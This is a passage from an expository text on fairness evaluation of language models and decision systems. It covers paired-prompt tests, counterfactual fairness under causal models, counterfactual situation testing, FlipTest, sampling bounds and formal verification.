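Even with a well-written pair, an evaluator can be misled by reading too much into one answer. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, with 30 requests for career advice. Each request began with one of eight descriptions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", that combined two ages, two genders and two nationalities. Neither model refused any request. The researchers also measured the tone of the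 answers, including how often they contained hedging words such as "might" or "perhaps".

GPT-4 hedged more with younger men born in the US than with older women born in the US, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.40 (p = 0.012). The paper defines these scores as hedging words per 100 words, but every reported average is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that they are counts per answer. In that case, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words across 30 answers with the younger men and 12 across 30 answers with the older women.

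The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. Eight identities form 28 pairs, so testing hedging and sentiment in two models takes 112 tests. Even if identity had no effect, we would expect about five or six of these tests to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The paper's lists of the largest gaps contain three such results, and the p-values are not corrected for the number of tests. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, which fits the results better than the paper's references to "systematic" disparities.

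### Telling bias from random variation

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a lender uses a language model that approves a certain application 60% of the time, whether the applicant is a woman or a man. If an evaluator runs each version once, the two decisions will differ with probability

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Almost half of such pairs would look like discrimination, although sex has no effect.

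One remedy is to run the same version twice and see how often the decisions differ. Here they would also differ 48% of the time, so the swap adds nothing to the ordinary variation. Another is to run each version many times and compare the approval rates. This can reveal bias in a single pair, but the evaluator would need roughly 380 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 between the woman's and the man's approval rates.

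An evaluator with many pairs can instead look at the direction of the differences. Random variation should favour women about as often as men, whereas bias favours one side. McNemar's test sets aside the pairs that received the same decision and checks whether the rest are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. If 15 pairs received different decisions, a split of 12 to 3 is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but a split of 11 to 4 is not (p = 0.12). The test can miss a system that favours women in some kinds of application and men in others, because the two effects cancel out.

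Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to use McNemar's test to check whether models refuse requests about one community more often than requests about another. They expect about 15 of their 50 pairs to differ, in which case the test will reliably detect a pattern only if at least about 84% of the differences go the same way. They will ask every question three times and use the majority result. They will also run the whole test twice and accept a finding only if it is significant both times, after correcting for the number of tests. They published these rules before testing any model, so they cannot choose the comparisons that look worst.

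### When the answers should differ

Repeated runs can show that a difference is real, but not that it is unfair. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAFFE, a tool that generated 72,384 pairs of prompts from 1,508 known stereotypes. The researchers tested three models on a sample of 10,858 pairs. A pair failed if the similarity between the two answers was below 0.9, where 1 means identical. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the pairs, Mistral 7B 89% and Llama 2 93%.

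These figures depend heavily on how CAFFE measures similarity. They come from latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words they use and how those words tend to occur together. When CAFFE compared the answers using BERT, a neural network that represents the meaning of text, GPT-4o mini failed no more than 6.3% of the pairs. CAFFE uses latent semantic analysis because it detected the most violations, but without an independent judgement of which answers were unfair, a measure that flags more pairs is not necessarily more accurate. The failure rate also depends on the similarity threshold. In a later test of question answering, GPT-4o mini failed 71% of the pairs at a threshold of 0.9, but the median similarity was 0.825, so most of the pairs would have passed at the threshold of 0.7 that the paper uses in its worked example.

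Many of the differences may also be appropriate. In one pair, the first question is how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men, and the second is the same question about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss homophobia, which would be out of place in the second. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that not every difference in meaning is unfair and leave the final judgement to a human tester. So the high failure rates are better read as the share of answers that someone might want to check than as a rate of discrimination.

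### Training models to ignore the attribute

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, deal with this problem by labelling their pairs first. The researchers, most of them at Meta, collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in gender or race. They labelled each pair "invariant" if both people should get the same answer, "dependent" if the answer needs to take the attribute into account, or "agnostic" if either approach is acceptable. They then trained a model to give equally good answers to both prompts in the invariant pairs. They acknowledge that people may dispute the labels, much as people may dispute a similarity metric.

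Their experiments suggest that ordinary training can make unequal treatment worse. Developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scores its answers. When the researchers changed only the race or gender in a prompt, the reward model scored the same answer higher for prompts about white people and men. The training method they used compares only answers to the same prompt, so a constant difference in scores does no harm. But if the reward model scores warm answers higher for women and direct ones higher for men, training will make the language model write differently for each.

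The most successful remedy scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. For a prompt x about a woman, the training tries to reduce

gap = average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)),

where r is the reward, y stands for the model's answers to x, and y′ stands for its answers to the matching prompt about a man. The function τ is itself an attribute swap, which rewrites those answers so that they refer to a woman. If the reward model scores every answer to x a little too low, both averages fall by the same amount and the gap stays the same. The training also reduces the corresponding gap under the man's prompt.

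Three language models rated the answers for differences in substance and tone, assumptions about the person's abilities, and unnecessary remarks about identity. This method scored best. A stricter alternative trained the model to predict the same next word for both prompts. It did well on yes-or-no questions but much worse on open-ended ones, where the two answers began alike and then diverged. A model could therefore pass an audit limited to yes-or-no questions and still give women and men different advice.

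All the methods slowed the growth of the gaps during reinforcement learning, but none stopped it. The model treated people most equally before this stage, when it had learned only from 10,000 conversations that did not mention people, but its answers were much less helpful then.

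## Building counterfactual people with a causal model

An attribute swap compares A with a man who has her income of 40,000. But if employers pay women less than men for the same work, A would probably have earned more as a man, and the lender might have given that man a better score. Which man is the right comparison depends on whether the evaluator is testing the lender's own treatment of women or the effects of disadvantages that began elsewhere. The evaluator can't observe what A would have earned as a man, so they have to calculate it from assumptions about what sex affects.

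### Rebuilding a record in three steps

A structural causal model states these assumptions as equations. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which a model consists of the variables in the data (V), background factors that none of those variables cause (U), and a function for each variable that calculates it from its causes (F). Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects gives a causal graph.

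Alvarez and Ruggieri illustrate the idea with an invented bank whose female applicants earn and save less because of their sex. With average values for the penalties, which in the original vary at random from woman to woman, the equations are

salary = u₁ − 15,000 × W

balance = 0.3 × salary − 1,200 × W + u₂.

W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and u₁ and u₂ stand for everything else that affects salary and balance. The bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × balance is more than 225,000, and it doesn't use the applicant's sex in the decision.

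One of the women the bank refuses has a salary of 35,000. The paper gives her account balance as 7,048 in the introduction and 7,948 in the experiments, and the second figure fits the equations better. Calculating what her record would be if she were a man takes three steps.

1. **Abduction** works out her background factors from her real record. Her u₁ is 35,000 + 15,000 = 50,000. Her u₂ is 7,948 − 10,500 + 1,200 = −1,352, so she has saved slightly less than the model would predict.
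2. **Action** changes W from 1 to 0 and leaves the background factors alone.
3. **Prediction** runs the equations again. The salary becomes 50,000, and the balance becomes 15,000 − 1,352 = 13,648.

Alvarez and Ruggieri report a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 for the constructed man. Their figures differ from the ones above, probably because they estimated the penalties from the data. Most of the rise in the balance comes from the higher salary, not from the direct effect of sex on savings.

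The bank would refuse this man too, since his total of about 120,000 is far below the cut-off. A woman with a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 24,300 has a total of 206,500, so the bank also refuses her. But as a man she would have a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 30,000, for a total of 250,000, and would get the loan.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a system counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same decision with a different sensitive attribute. As a formula,

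P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ is the system's decision, A is the sensitive attribute and X stands for the other features. The subscript A←a′ means that the three steps have set the attribute to a′. Both sides start from the same real record, so the formula compares a person with another version of that person. It uses probabilities because a record may not reveal someone's background factors exactly. The bank meets the condition for the woman who earns 35,000 and breaks it for the woman who earns 85,000.

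A system is certain to comply if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect. For example, the bank could base its decisions on u₁ and u₂ instead of salary and balance.

This sometimes means a developer should use the sensitive attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race overcharges these drivers. If it includes race in a linear model, the model can subtract the part of the preference due to race and keep the part due to aggression.

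The condition is also demanding. Suppose a lender knew with certainty who would default, and some people would default only because prejudiced employers had refused to hire them. Decisions based on that knowledge would still not be counterfactually fair. The lender could object that it needs borrowers who can repay, and it could make the same objection to adjusting women's incomes for unequal pay.

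Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex affect all three, so no feature in the data was safe to use directly. One of their fair models instead used an estimate of each student's "knowledge", a background factor they assumed was unrelated to race and sex. Another used the part of each student's grades and test score that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a model with every feature, 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, 0.929 for the knowledge model, and 0.918 for the other fair model. The fair models were only slightly less accurate, but they are fair only if the assumptions about knowledge and race are correct.

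### Situation testing around a constructed man

Ordinary situation testing compares the women nearest to a complainant with the men nearest to her. Counterfactual situation testing, which Alvarez and Ruggieri developed, keeps the same women but looks for men near the man she would have been:

Δp = (refusals among the k women nearest to her)/k − (refusals among the k men nearest to her counterfactual)/k.

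A result above 0 counts as potential discrimination. They applied both methods to 5,000 artificial applicants to the bank, 1,712 of them women. The figures in brackets are the statistically significant cases.

| Neighbours in each group (k) | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| 50 | 84 (65) | 342 (331) |
| 250 | 204 (148) | 534 (519) |

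With k = 15, the new method found all 55 cases that the ordinary method found, plus 233 others. In those 233, the bank had refused 92% of the women near the complainant and 99% of the men near her, so similar men did no better than she did. But it had refused only 5% of the men near her counterfactual.

The extra cases therefore come from the penalties on women's salaries and savings, not from unequal treatment of people with the same finances. Alvarez and Ruggieri intend this, since they designed the method to detect indirect discrimination under EU law, where a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects. They accept that the bank might still justify using salary. They also concede that looking for such effects in data known to be biased can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

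The ordinary method's 55 cases are less convincing than they look, because slightly imperfect matches were enough to produce a finding of discrimination. The bank's rule ignores sex, so a woman and a man with identical finances always get the same decision. In these cases, the women's average finances put them just below the cut-off, at about 224,800, and the matched men's put them just above it, at about 227,900.

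#### Confidence intervals

Alvarez and Ruggieri add a confidence interval to each result, because a court will want to know whether a difference could be due to chance. At the usual 5% level, its lower limit is

Δp − 1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/k),

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates among the women and the men. A case is significant if the lower limit is above 0. For one complainant, the bank had refused 13 of 16 women and none of 16 men, so Δp was 0.81 and the lower limit was 0.65. For another, it had refused all 16 women and 15 of the 16 men. Δp was 0.06, but the lower limit was −0.04, so the difference could easily be chance.

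The formula fails when the difference is most extreme. If the bank refused all 16 women and none of the 16 men, the expression under the root is 0 and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, even though 32 people are too few to rule out any uncertainty. Methods designed for small samples avoid this problem. No version of the interval accounts for errors in the causal model, which could give every constructed man the wrong features.

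#### Discrimination by a counterfactually fair model

Each group of 16 consists of either the complainant or her counterfactual, plus that person's 15 neighbours. With these groups, the method found 420 cases of discrimination. In 376 of them, the bank refused the woman but would have approved her if she were a man, which breaks counterfactual fairness. In the other 44, the woman and her counterfactual received the same decision. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that a model can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate.

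The phrase suits those 44 comparisons but not the bank's model as a whole, which fails the condition for 376 women. All 44 women had received their loans, so none could complain of being refused. The bank refused nobody in the male groups for these cases, so it also approved all 44 constructed men, and each woman got the same decision as her counterfactual. The method detected that the bank had refused about a third of the people in the female groups, which is useful evidence of a pattern near the cut-off.

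#### Results for race and sex

Alvarez and Ruggieri also applied an invented admissions rule to the law school data. With k = 15, the ordinary method found 33 cases of discrimination against non-white applicants and the counterfactual method found 256. For women, the totals were 77 and 78. These are so close because sex has only a weak effect on grades and test scores in the causal model, as Kusner and colleagues had found in these data. Changing a woman's sex therefore hardly changes her record, and both methods look for men with nearly the same grades and scores.

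Only 8 non-white women counted as victims when the method had to find discrimination by race and by sex in separate tests, compared with 130 when it treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute. Most of the additional women had failed to qualify in the separate tests because the test for sex found almost nothing. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises only claims that treat race and sex separately, so a lawyer may have to choose the stronger attribute and drop the other.

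#### The need for real neighbours

Counterfactual situation testing still needs real men who are similar to the constructed one. C had no close match among the men even after an adjustment for unequal pay. If a woman already earns more than most men, the adjustment can make matching harder, because her counterfactual may earn more than any man in the data. Alvarez and Ruggieri allow evaluators to set a caliper, a limit on how different a match can be, but then some women have no comparison group. A direct test of counterfactual fairness avoids matching by running the system on the constructed record. But if the data contain nobody similar to that record, the system's output is an extrapolation.

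### Pairing whole groups without a causal graph

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids both the causal graph and the extrapolation by matching one group as a whole to the other. It uses optimal transport, which also underlies the earthmover distance, to find the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between paired people. Because the distances are squared, one very distant pair can add more to the total than several moderately distant ones.

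In the loan example, the pairing with the smallest total squared distance is C with D, A with E, and B with F, instead of A with D, B with E, and C with F. This matches the poorest woman to the poorest man and so on up the scale, but it separates A and D, the two most similar applicants. FlipTest therefore tends to compare people who hold the same position in their own groups, much as Lahoti and colleagues did when they ranked the groups separately. It also depends on the same view that unequal opportunities explain the difference between the groups.

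The flipset is the set of people whose decision differs from their counterpart's. With a cut-off of 0.50, the lender refuses A and C but approves their counterparts, so both women are in the negative flipset. The positive flipset, which contains approved women whose counterparts the lender refused, is empty. Under an exact one-to-one pairing, the two flipsets are the same size only if statistical parity holds. The difference between their sizes therefore adds nothing to a comparison of approval rates, but their members can show which women the system treats worse.

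In an exact pairing, one person's counterpart can change greatly when other people join or leave the sample. Black and colleagues instead train a generative adversarial network to turn each woman's record into a man's while changing it as little as possible. The new records resemble those of real men, so the system under test has already processed similar cases.

One test of this method used an artificial hiring system that considered work experience and hair length and had been trained to hire women and men at similar rates. It hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men, which looks fair. Yet it rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it rejected. The 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The system had favoured long hair, which raised the number of women it hired but disadvantaged women with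 short hair.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. With hiring rates of 30% and 27%, an exact pairing would give flipsets that differ in size by about 300 people, not 500. In a separate check with two identical groups, where an ideal pairing would produce no flips, the network produced 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other out of 10,000.

FlipTest also gave results similar to the causal method's on the law school data. A model that predicted which students would finish in the top half of their class gave 811 Black applicants a worse result than their causal counterfactuals, and 835 a worse result than their FlipTest counterparts. Neither method found any Black applicants who got a better result than their counterparts. This case favours FlipTest because the causal model attributes the whole difference between the groups' scores to race and sex. Rebuilding Black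 applicants' records as white ones should then produce roughly the distribution of real white applicants, which FlipTest is designed to match. If part of the difference had another cause, the two methods could disagree.

### Records written by a language model

A third option is to have a language model decide what else should change. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compared records written this way with plain attribute swaps, using data on children who might have a urinary tract infection and on the COMPAS defendants. They gave Llama 3 8B a real record and asked what it would look like if the person's race were different. They told it to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. They could run this small model locally to keep health data private.

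The model had up to five attempts at each record. If none was valid, the researchers counted a failure and left the person out. They then ran an algorithm that infers a causal structure from the data, and discarded generated records that contradicted it. This left 271 of 398 records for the children and 2,853 of 3,696 for the defendants.

The researchers wanted to make a prediction model less sensitive to race. They compared the model's internal activity for the two versions of each record, took the difference as the direction that represents race, and shifted the activity along it. The table shows how much this changed the model's accuracy and the average gap between its predictions for the two versions. A direction learned from one dataset could be tested on the same dataset or the other one.

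| Source of the direction | Tested on | Change in gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, children | Children | −0.154 | −0.055 |
| Swaps, children | Defendants | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| Swaps, defendants | Children | −0.125 | −0.010 |
| Swaps, defendants | Defendants | +0.165 | −0.025 |
| Written, children | Children | −0.021 | 0 |
| Written, children | Defendants | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Written, defendants | Children | −0.088 | 0 |
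| Written, defendants | Defendants | −0.046 | −0.006 |

Swaps usually reduced the gap more but also lowered accuracy more, and in one case they made the gap much larger. Anderson and colleagues suggest that swaps create unrealistic records, so that the direction partly reflects this lack of realism as well as race. They acknowledge that they cannot establish this from the comparison, because the two sets of records also differed in size and only the written ones went through the filter.

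Leaving out failed rewrites, like using a caliper, may exclude people with unusual combinations of features from the results, because their records may be the hardest to rewrite. The filter is also only as good as its algorithm, which assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. And while critics can dispute the equations an evaluator writes down, they can see a language model's assumptions about race only through the changes it makes.

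### Whether race or sex can change while the rest stays fixed

Some critics reject the idea of a counterfactual person. In 2018 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticised tests of discrimination that change someone's race and hold everything else equal. As Alvarez and Ruggieri summarise the argument, race and sex are social categories that have shaped people's opportunities for generations. A woman and a man with the same salary may have needed very different amounts of effort to earn it, so treating them as alike ignores part of what sex means as a social category.

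Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the criticism to causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that one causal pathway can change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If lower pay and more unpaid care work partly make up the position of women in a society, then drawing a causal arrow from sex to salary is a mistake, like drawing one from being a bachelor to being unmarried. They propose diagrams of the features that make up a category, which people could use to discuss how its meaning would change if those features were different.

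Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow a computer to change a person's race. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of social hierarchy, they doubt that it can vary separately from that hierarchy and the struggle against it. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait of individuals, which they consider outdated and harmful. They also argue that no causal model is neutral, because people in different social positions will draw different ones. They want developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted and which features they held fixed, but they do not call for a ban on the method.

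Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that critics have overlooked how causal counterfactuals work. Attribute swaps and ordinary situation testing hold everything else equal, but a structural causal model also changes whatever the sensitive attribute affects. That is why the constructed man in their example earns over 15,000 more than the woman. This is a good answer to Kasirzadeh and Smart's description of counterfactual fairness, in which the person's other features stay the same. Kusner and colleagues' definition of it holds constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute.

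The reply is less effective against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that sex and salary are not separate enough for one to cause the other. Adding more arrows to the model does not address that. In a different defence, Kusner and colleagues treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make, such as putting a different name on a job application. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on what the perception of race is either.

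An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by asking a narrower question, such as what A would have earned if employers had paid her the same as men in the same job. Answering it does not require imagining A as a man, and wage data can help. This approach covers only the disadvantages that the evaluator thinks to list, but it produces the same kind of adjusted record and makes the adjustment's purpose clear.

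### Different models, different counterparts

People who accept causal counterfactuals can still disagree about which arrows belong in the graph. For the woman with a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 24,300, the choice of arrows determines whether the bank appears to discriminate.

| What sex affects directly | Counterpart's salary | Counterpart's balance | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85,000 | 24,300 | Refuse |
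| Balance only | 85,000 | 25,500 | Refuse |
| Salary only | 100,000 | 28,800 | Approve |
| Both | 100,000 | 30,000 | Approve |

The first row is an ordinary attribute swap. Data can show that women earn less than men, but data alone can't show that sex is the reason. If the bank's records omit poorer men because those men applied at another branch, the gap reflects how the bank collected its data. A model that attributed the gap to sex would set the income of every woman's counterfactual too high. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that there is no hidden common cause and warn that this assumption is hard to test.

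Agreement on the causal graph would still not determine what each person would have earned as the other sex. Suppose that men earn 40,000, 50,000 or 60,000 in equal numbers, that women earn 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000 in equal numbers, and that sex is the only cause of the difference. In one model, every woman would earn 10,000 more as a man. In another, the order reverses, so the woman on 30,000 would earn 60,000 and the woman on 50,000 would earn 40,000. Both models predict the same salaries for women and for men. Even an impossible experiment that assigned sex at random could not distinguish between them, because it would show what each person earned as a man or as a woman, but never both. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge the general point that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

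This matters to a dispute about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to comparing groups. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair system satisfies statistical parity, and that a trivial change makes any system with statistical parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that causal models can agree on all the data and still disagree about which systems are fair. In the salary example, suppose a lender approves the two higher-paid thirds of each sex, so statistical parity holds. Under the first model, every woman would receive the same decision if she were a man. Under the second, the lender refuses the woman on 30,000 but would have approved her as a man, and approves the woman on 50,000 but would have refused her as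 a man. Silva's reply defends the concept, but it also means that an evaluator's finding about a particular woman can depend on a choice of causal model that no data could correct.

The second model is far-fetched, and evaluators can reasonably prefer one in which people who do well as women would also do well as men. But that preference is an assumption about people's lives, so Alvarez and Ruggieri want the parties to agree on the model before testing. If they can't agree, an evaluator can repeat the test under each proposed model, just as one can with several similarity metrics. In the table, the bank's decision changes only if the model assumes that sex lowers salary. The parties could therefore stop arguing about savings and look for outside evidence on whether employers underpay women.

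## What a finite set of pairs can prove

The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of people who might apply for a loan, but an evaluator sees only the pairs in a sample. One pair that breaks the condition, such as A and D, proves that the lender violates it, but a sample with no such pair doesn't prove that the lender satisfies it.

### How many pairs, and how few close ones

A thousand applicants form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A computer can check them all in seconds, but most are weak tests, because the condition allows very different scores for people who are far apart. Suppose incomes are spread evenly over a range of 100,000 and credit histories over 20 years. Under the loan formula, only about 390 of the 499,500 pairs would be as close as A and D. If half of the applicants were women, about half of those pairs would match a woman with a man.

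The evaluator also wants to know about future applicants. Suppose 100 independent pairs show no violation. If a share v of all pairs in the population break the condition, the chance of this result is (1 − v)^100. That chance falls to 5% when

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03,

so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is still about 3%. (For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of pairs is a good approximation.) Three per cent of 499,500 is nearly 15,000 pairs, far more than the 390 closest ones. A lender could break the condition for every pair as close as A and D, and 100 random pairs would include none of them about 92% of the time. Drawing the 100 pairs at random from the close pairs alone is more informative, since the 3% then refers to the pairs that matter most.

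Pairs that share a person are not independent. Suppose a lender scores half of all men too generously, and an evaluator compares 100 similar women with one man, D. If D belongs to the other half, all 100 pairs comply, although half of such pairs in the population break the condition. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) avoids this problem by using each person in only one pair. A thousand people then give 500 pairs, and if no pair breaks the condition, the upper bound is 0.6%. An evaluator who wrongly treated all 499,500 possible pairs as independent would report a bound about a thousand times lower.

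### Why no sample can certify every pair

A larger sample lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a small group, a sample of 1,000 will include no one from that group about 90% of the time. A lender that refused the whole group could then comply perfectly on the sample.

The evaluator may not know the full metric either. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) considers a panel of experts who supply distances for a limited number of pairs. If the metric can take any form, those distances can't be used to infer any others. Any remaining pair might be at distance 0, so only a system that treated everyone identically would be certain to comply.

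Knowing the whole metric does not always help. Rothblum and Yona imagine two metrics. The first puts any two different people at distance 1, so every system complies. The second puts each person who has a positive outcome at distance 0 from a secret partner who has a negative one. A compliant system must then treat both partners alike, so it is wrong half of the time. Given a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient program can tell the two metrics apart. An efficient program that has to guarantee fairness for every pair must therefore produce a useless system under both, even though a perfectly accurate system would be fair under the first. Rothblum and Yona concede that these metrics are contrived, and their result concerns building fair systems more than testing them.

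### Approximate metric fairness

Rothblum and Yona's alternative is to require fairness for most pairs. A system h is approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

Pr(|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α.

γ is how far a pair may exceed the limit before it counts as a violation, and α is the largest share of pairs that may be violations. Among the six loan applicants, one of the 15 pairs is a violation when γ is 0, so α would have to be at least 0.067. When γ is 0.08, there are no violations.

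Unlike the original condition, this one carries over from a sample to the population. For many common types of model, a system that meets it on a large enough sample will almost certainly meet it in the population with slightly larger values of α and γ. Halving the allowed increase in both α and γ requires 16 times as many people in the sample.

The drawback is that the system "no longer holds any guarantee for any single individual". With α = 0.01, a lender could refuse any five of 1,000 identical applicants and approve the other 995, because only about 1% of pairs would contain one refusal and one approval. The definition does protect larger groups. With the same α, at most 10% of people can each form violating pairs with more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% can do so with more than half of it.

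Even α = 0.01 may be too lenient when close pairs are rare. With the evenly spread incomes and credit histories above, about 1% of pairs are within 0.07 of each other, so the lender could break the condition for all of them and still pass. An evaluator should set α well below the share of close pairs, or apply the definition only to close pairs.

### Metric multifairness

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum relax the condition so that nobody has to write down the whole metric. They define a comparison as any set of pairs, such as all pairs of a woman and a man who work in retail. A system f satisfies metric multifairness for a collection of comparisons if, for every comparison S in the collection,

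average |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average d(x, x′) + τ,

where both averages are over the pairs in S and τ is a small tolerance.

The experts need to supply few distances, because the number grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A million comparisons take only about twice as many distances as a thousand. But each comparison must contain a reasonable share of all pairs, or a random sample would include too few of its pairs to estimate the averages. Finding which comparison a system violates can also take a lot of computation when there are many comparisons.

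Averaging over many pairs can hide a violation that affects one individual. Comparing women and men who earn between 40,000 and 55,000 pairs each of A and B with each of D and E. The four score differences average 0.09 and the four distances average 0.175, so the lender passes, although A and D break the Lipschitz condition. A narrower comparison, limited to women and men within 5,000 of income and one year of credit history of each other, contains only A with D and B with E. The average difference is then 0.065 and the average distance is 0.05, so the lender fails if τ is below 0.015.

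This is why Kim, Reingold and Rothblum want a rich collection of overlapping comparisons. Comparing whole races or sexes would let a lender treat unqualified members of one group better than qualified members of another if the groups were far enough apart on average. Narrow comparisons come closer to protecting individuals. For example, if the pairs in a comparison are 0.02 apart on average and τ is 0.03, the scores in at least 75% of those pairs can differ by no more than the pair's distance plus 0.20, but nobody can say in advance whether a particular person is in one of the remaining pairs.

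People with unusual records get little protection under either definition, because they belong to no large group of similar people. Approximate metric fairness protects every sufficiently large group, including those nobody thought to list, while multifairness protects only the comparisons in the collection. However, checking approximate metric fairness requires the distance for each sampled pair.

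### Searching near each record

An evaluator can also search for the pairs most likely to show unfairness. In *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021), Maity, Xue and colleagues start from a real record and gradually move it towards a similar point where the model does worse. Their method builds on *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020), whose test worked only when the features could take a limited number of values.

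Each record has a known outcome y, such as whether the person repaid. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's prediction is. Starting from a record x₀, the search takes small steps that increase

ℓ(f(x), y) − λ d(x, x₀)²,

where λ determines how strongly distance counts against a point. The evaluator then divides the loss at the final point by the loss at the original record. A ratio near 1 means that the search found no similar point where the model did much worse.

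Over n records, let S be the average ratio and V its standard deviation. The test statistic is

T = S − 1.645 × V/√n,

the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The test rejects the model as unfair if T exceeds 1.25, a limit that Maity and colleagues adapted from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Alvarez and Ruggieri's confidence intervals each concern one complainant, whereas this interval concerns the model's average behaviour.

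Maity and colleagues tested four models that predict income from the Adult data without using sex or race. They learned a metric that ignores the combinations of features that best predict sex and race, so the search can change proxies for them, which an attribute swap cannot do. The table gives averages over ten runs. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the groups above and below the income threshold, and the gap is the average difference between women and men in true and false positive rates.

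| Model | Balanced accuracy | Gap | T | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.817 | −0.151 | 3.68 | 10 |
| Sex and race directions removed from data | 0.825 | −0.147 | 1.66 | 9 |
| Trained for group fairness | 0.800 | 0.001 | 5.71 | 10 |
| Trained for individual fairness | 0.765 | −0.074 | 1.02 | 0 |

Training for group fairness almost eliminated the gap between women and men but worsened the result on the individual fairness test. Maity and colleagues suggest that such methods may balance the groups by treating similar members of different groups differently. The model that passed had an advantage because it was trained with a metric learned in the same way as the one in the test. The metric may also ignore relevant differences. For example, if women in the data work fewer hours, it may partly disregard working hours, even though they are relevant to income.

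A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection. The test limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a fair model however long the search runs, but a short search may fail to detect an unfair one. Averaging can also hide unfairness. If the ratio were 1 for 98% of records and 10 for the other 2%, the average would be 1.18 and the model would pass. The test, like Wang and colleagues' permutation test, produces one result for the whole model.

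The search may also flag the better-treated member of a pair. Suppose the loan scores predict repayment and both A and D repaid. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss is 0.60 for D and 0.80 for A. Moving D's record to A's position gives a loss ratio of 1.34, but moving A's record to D's position would reduce the loss, so the search would not make that move. An evaluator looking for people treated badly should check where each search ended as well as where it began. The method also requires the model's gradients, which outside evaluators rarely have.

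### Proofs about every possible input

Formal verification, unlike a search for discriminatory instances, covers all possible inputs at once by treating the model as a set of equations. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) gives a solver two copies of a neural network, whose inputs may differ only in the sensitive attribute. The solver looks for input values that lead to different decisions. It either finds a violation, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

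The difficulty is the number of cases. Each neuron in these networks either passes on a positive signal or outputs 0, and the solver has to consider both. With 30 neurons, there are about a billion combinations. Fairify divides the possible inputs into smaller regions. Within each region, many neurons always output 0, so Fairify removes them before calling the solver.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates ranges instead of exact values, which is faster. If the range of possible outputs for a region of inputs is too wide to show whether the network is fair there, the tool splits the region and tries again. In one example, a hiring network uses an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and up to five years of experience, which gives 30 pairs. After two splits, the tool proves that 18 of them (60%) receive equal treatment. On larger networks it often finished in seconds, while Fairify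 often ran out of time after 30 minutes. But the percentage refers to possible inputs, so a network that is fair for 95% of them could still be unfair to many applicants if real people are concentrated in the other 5%.

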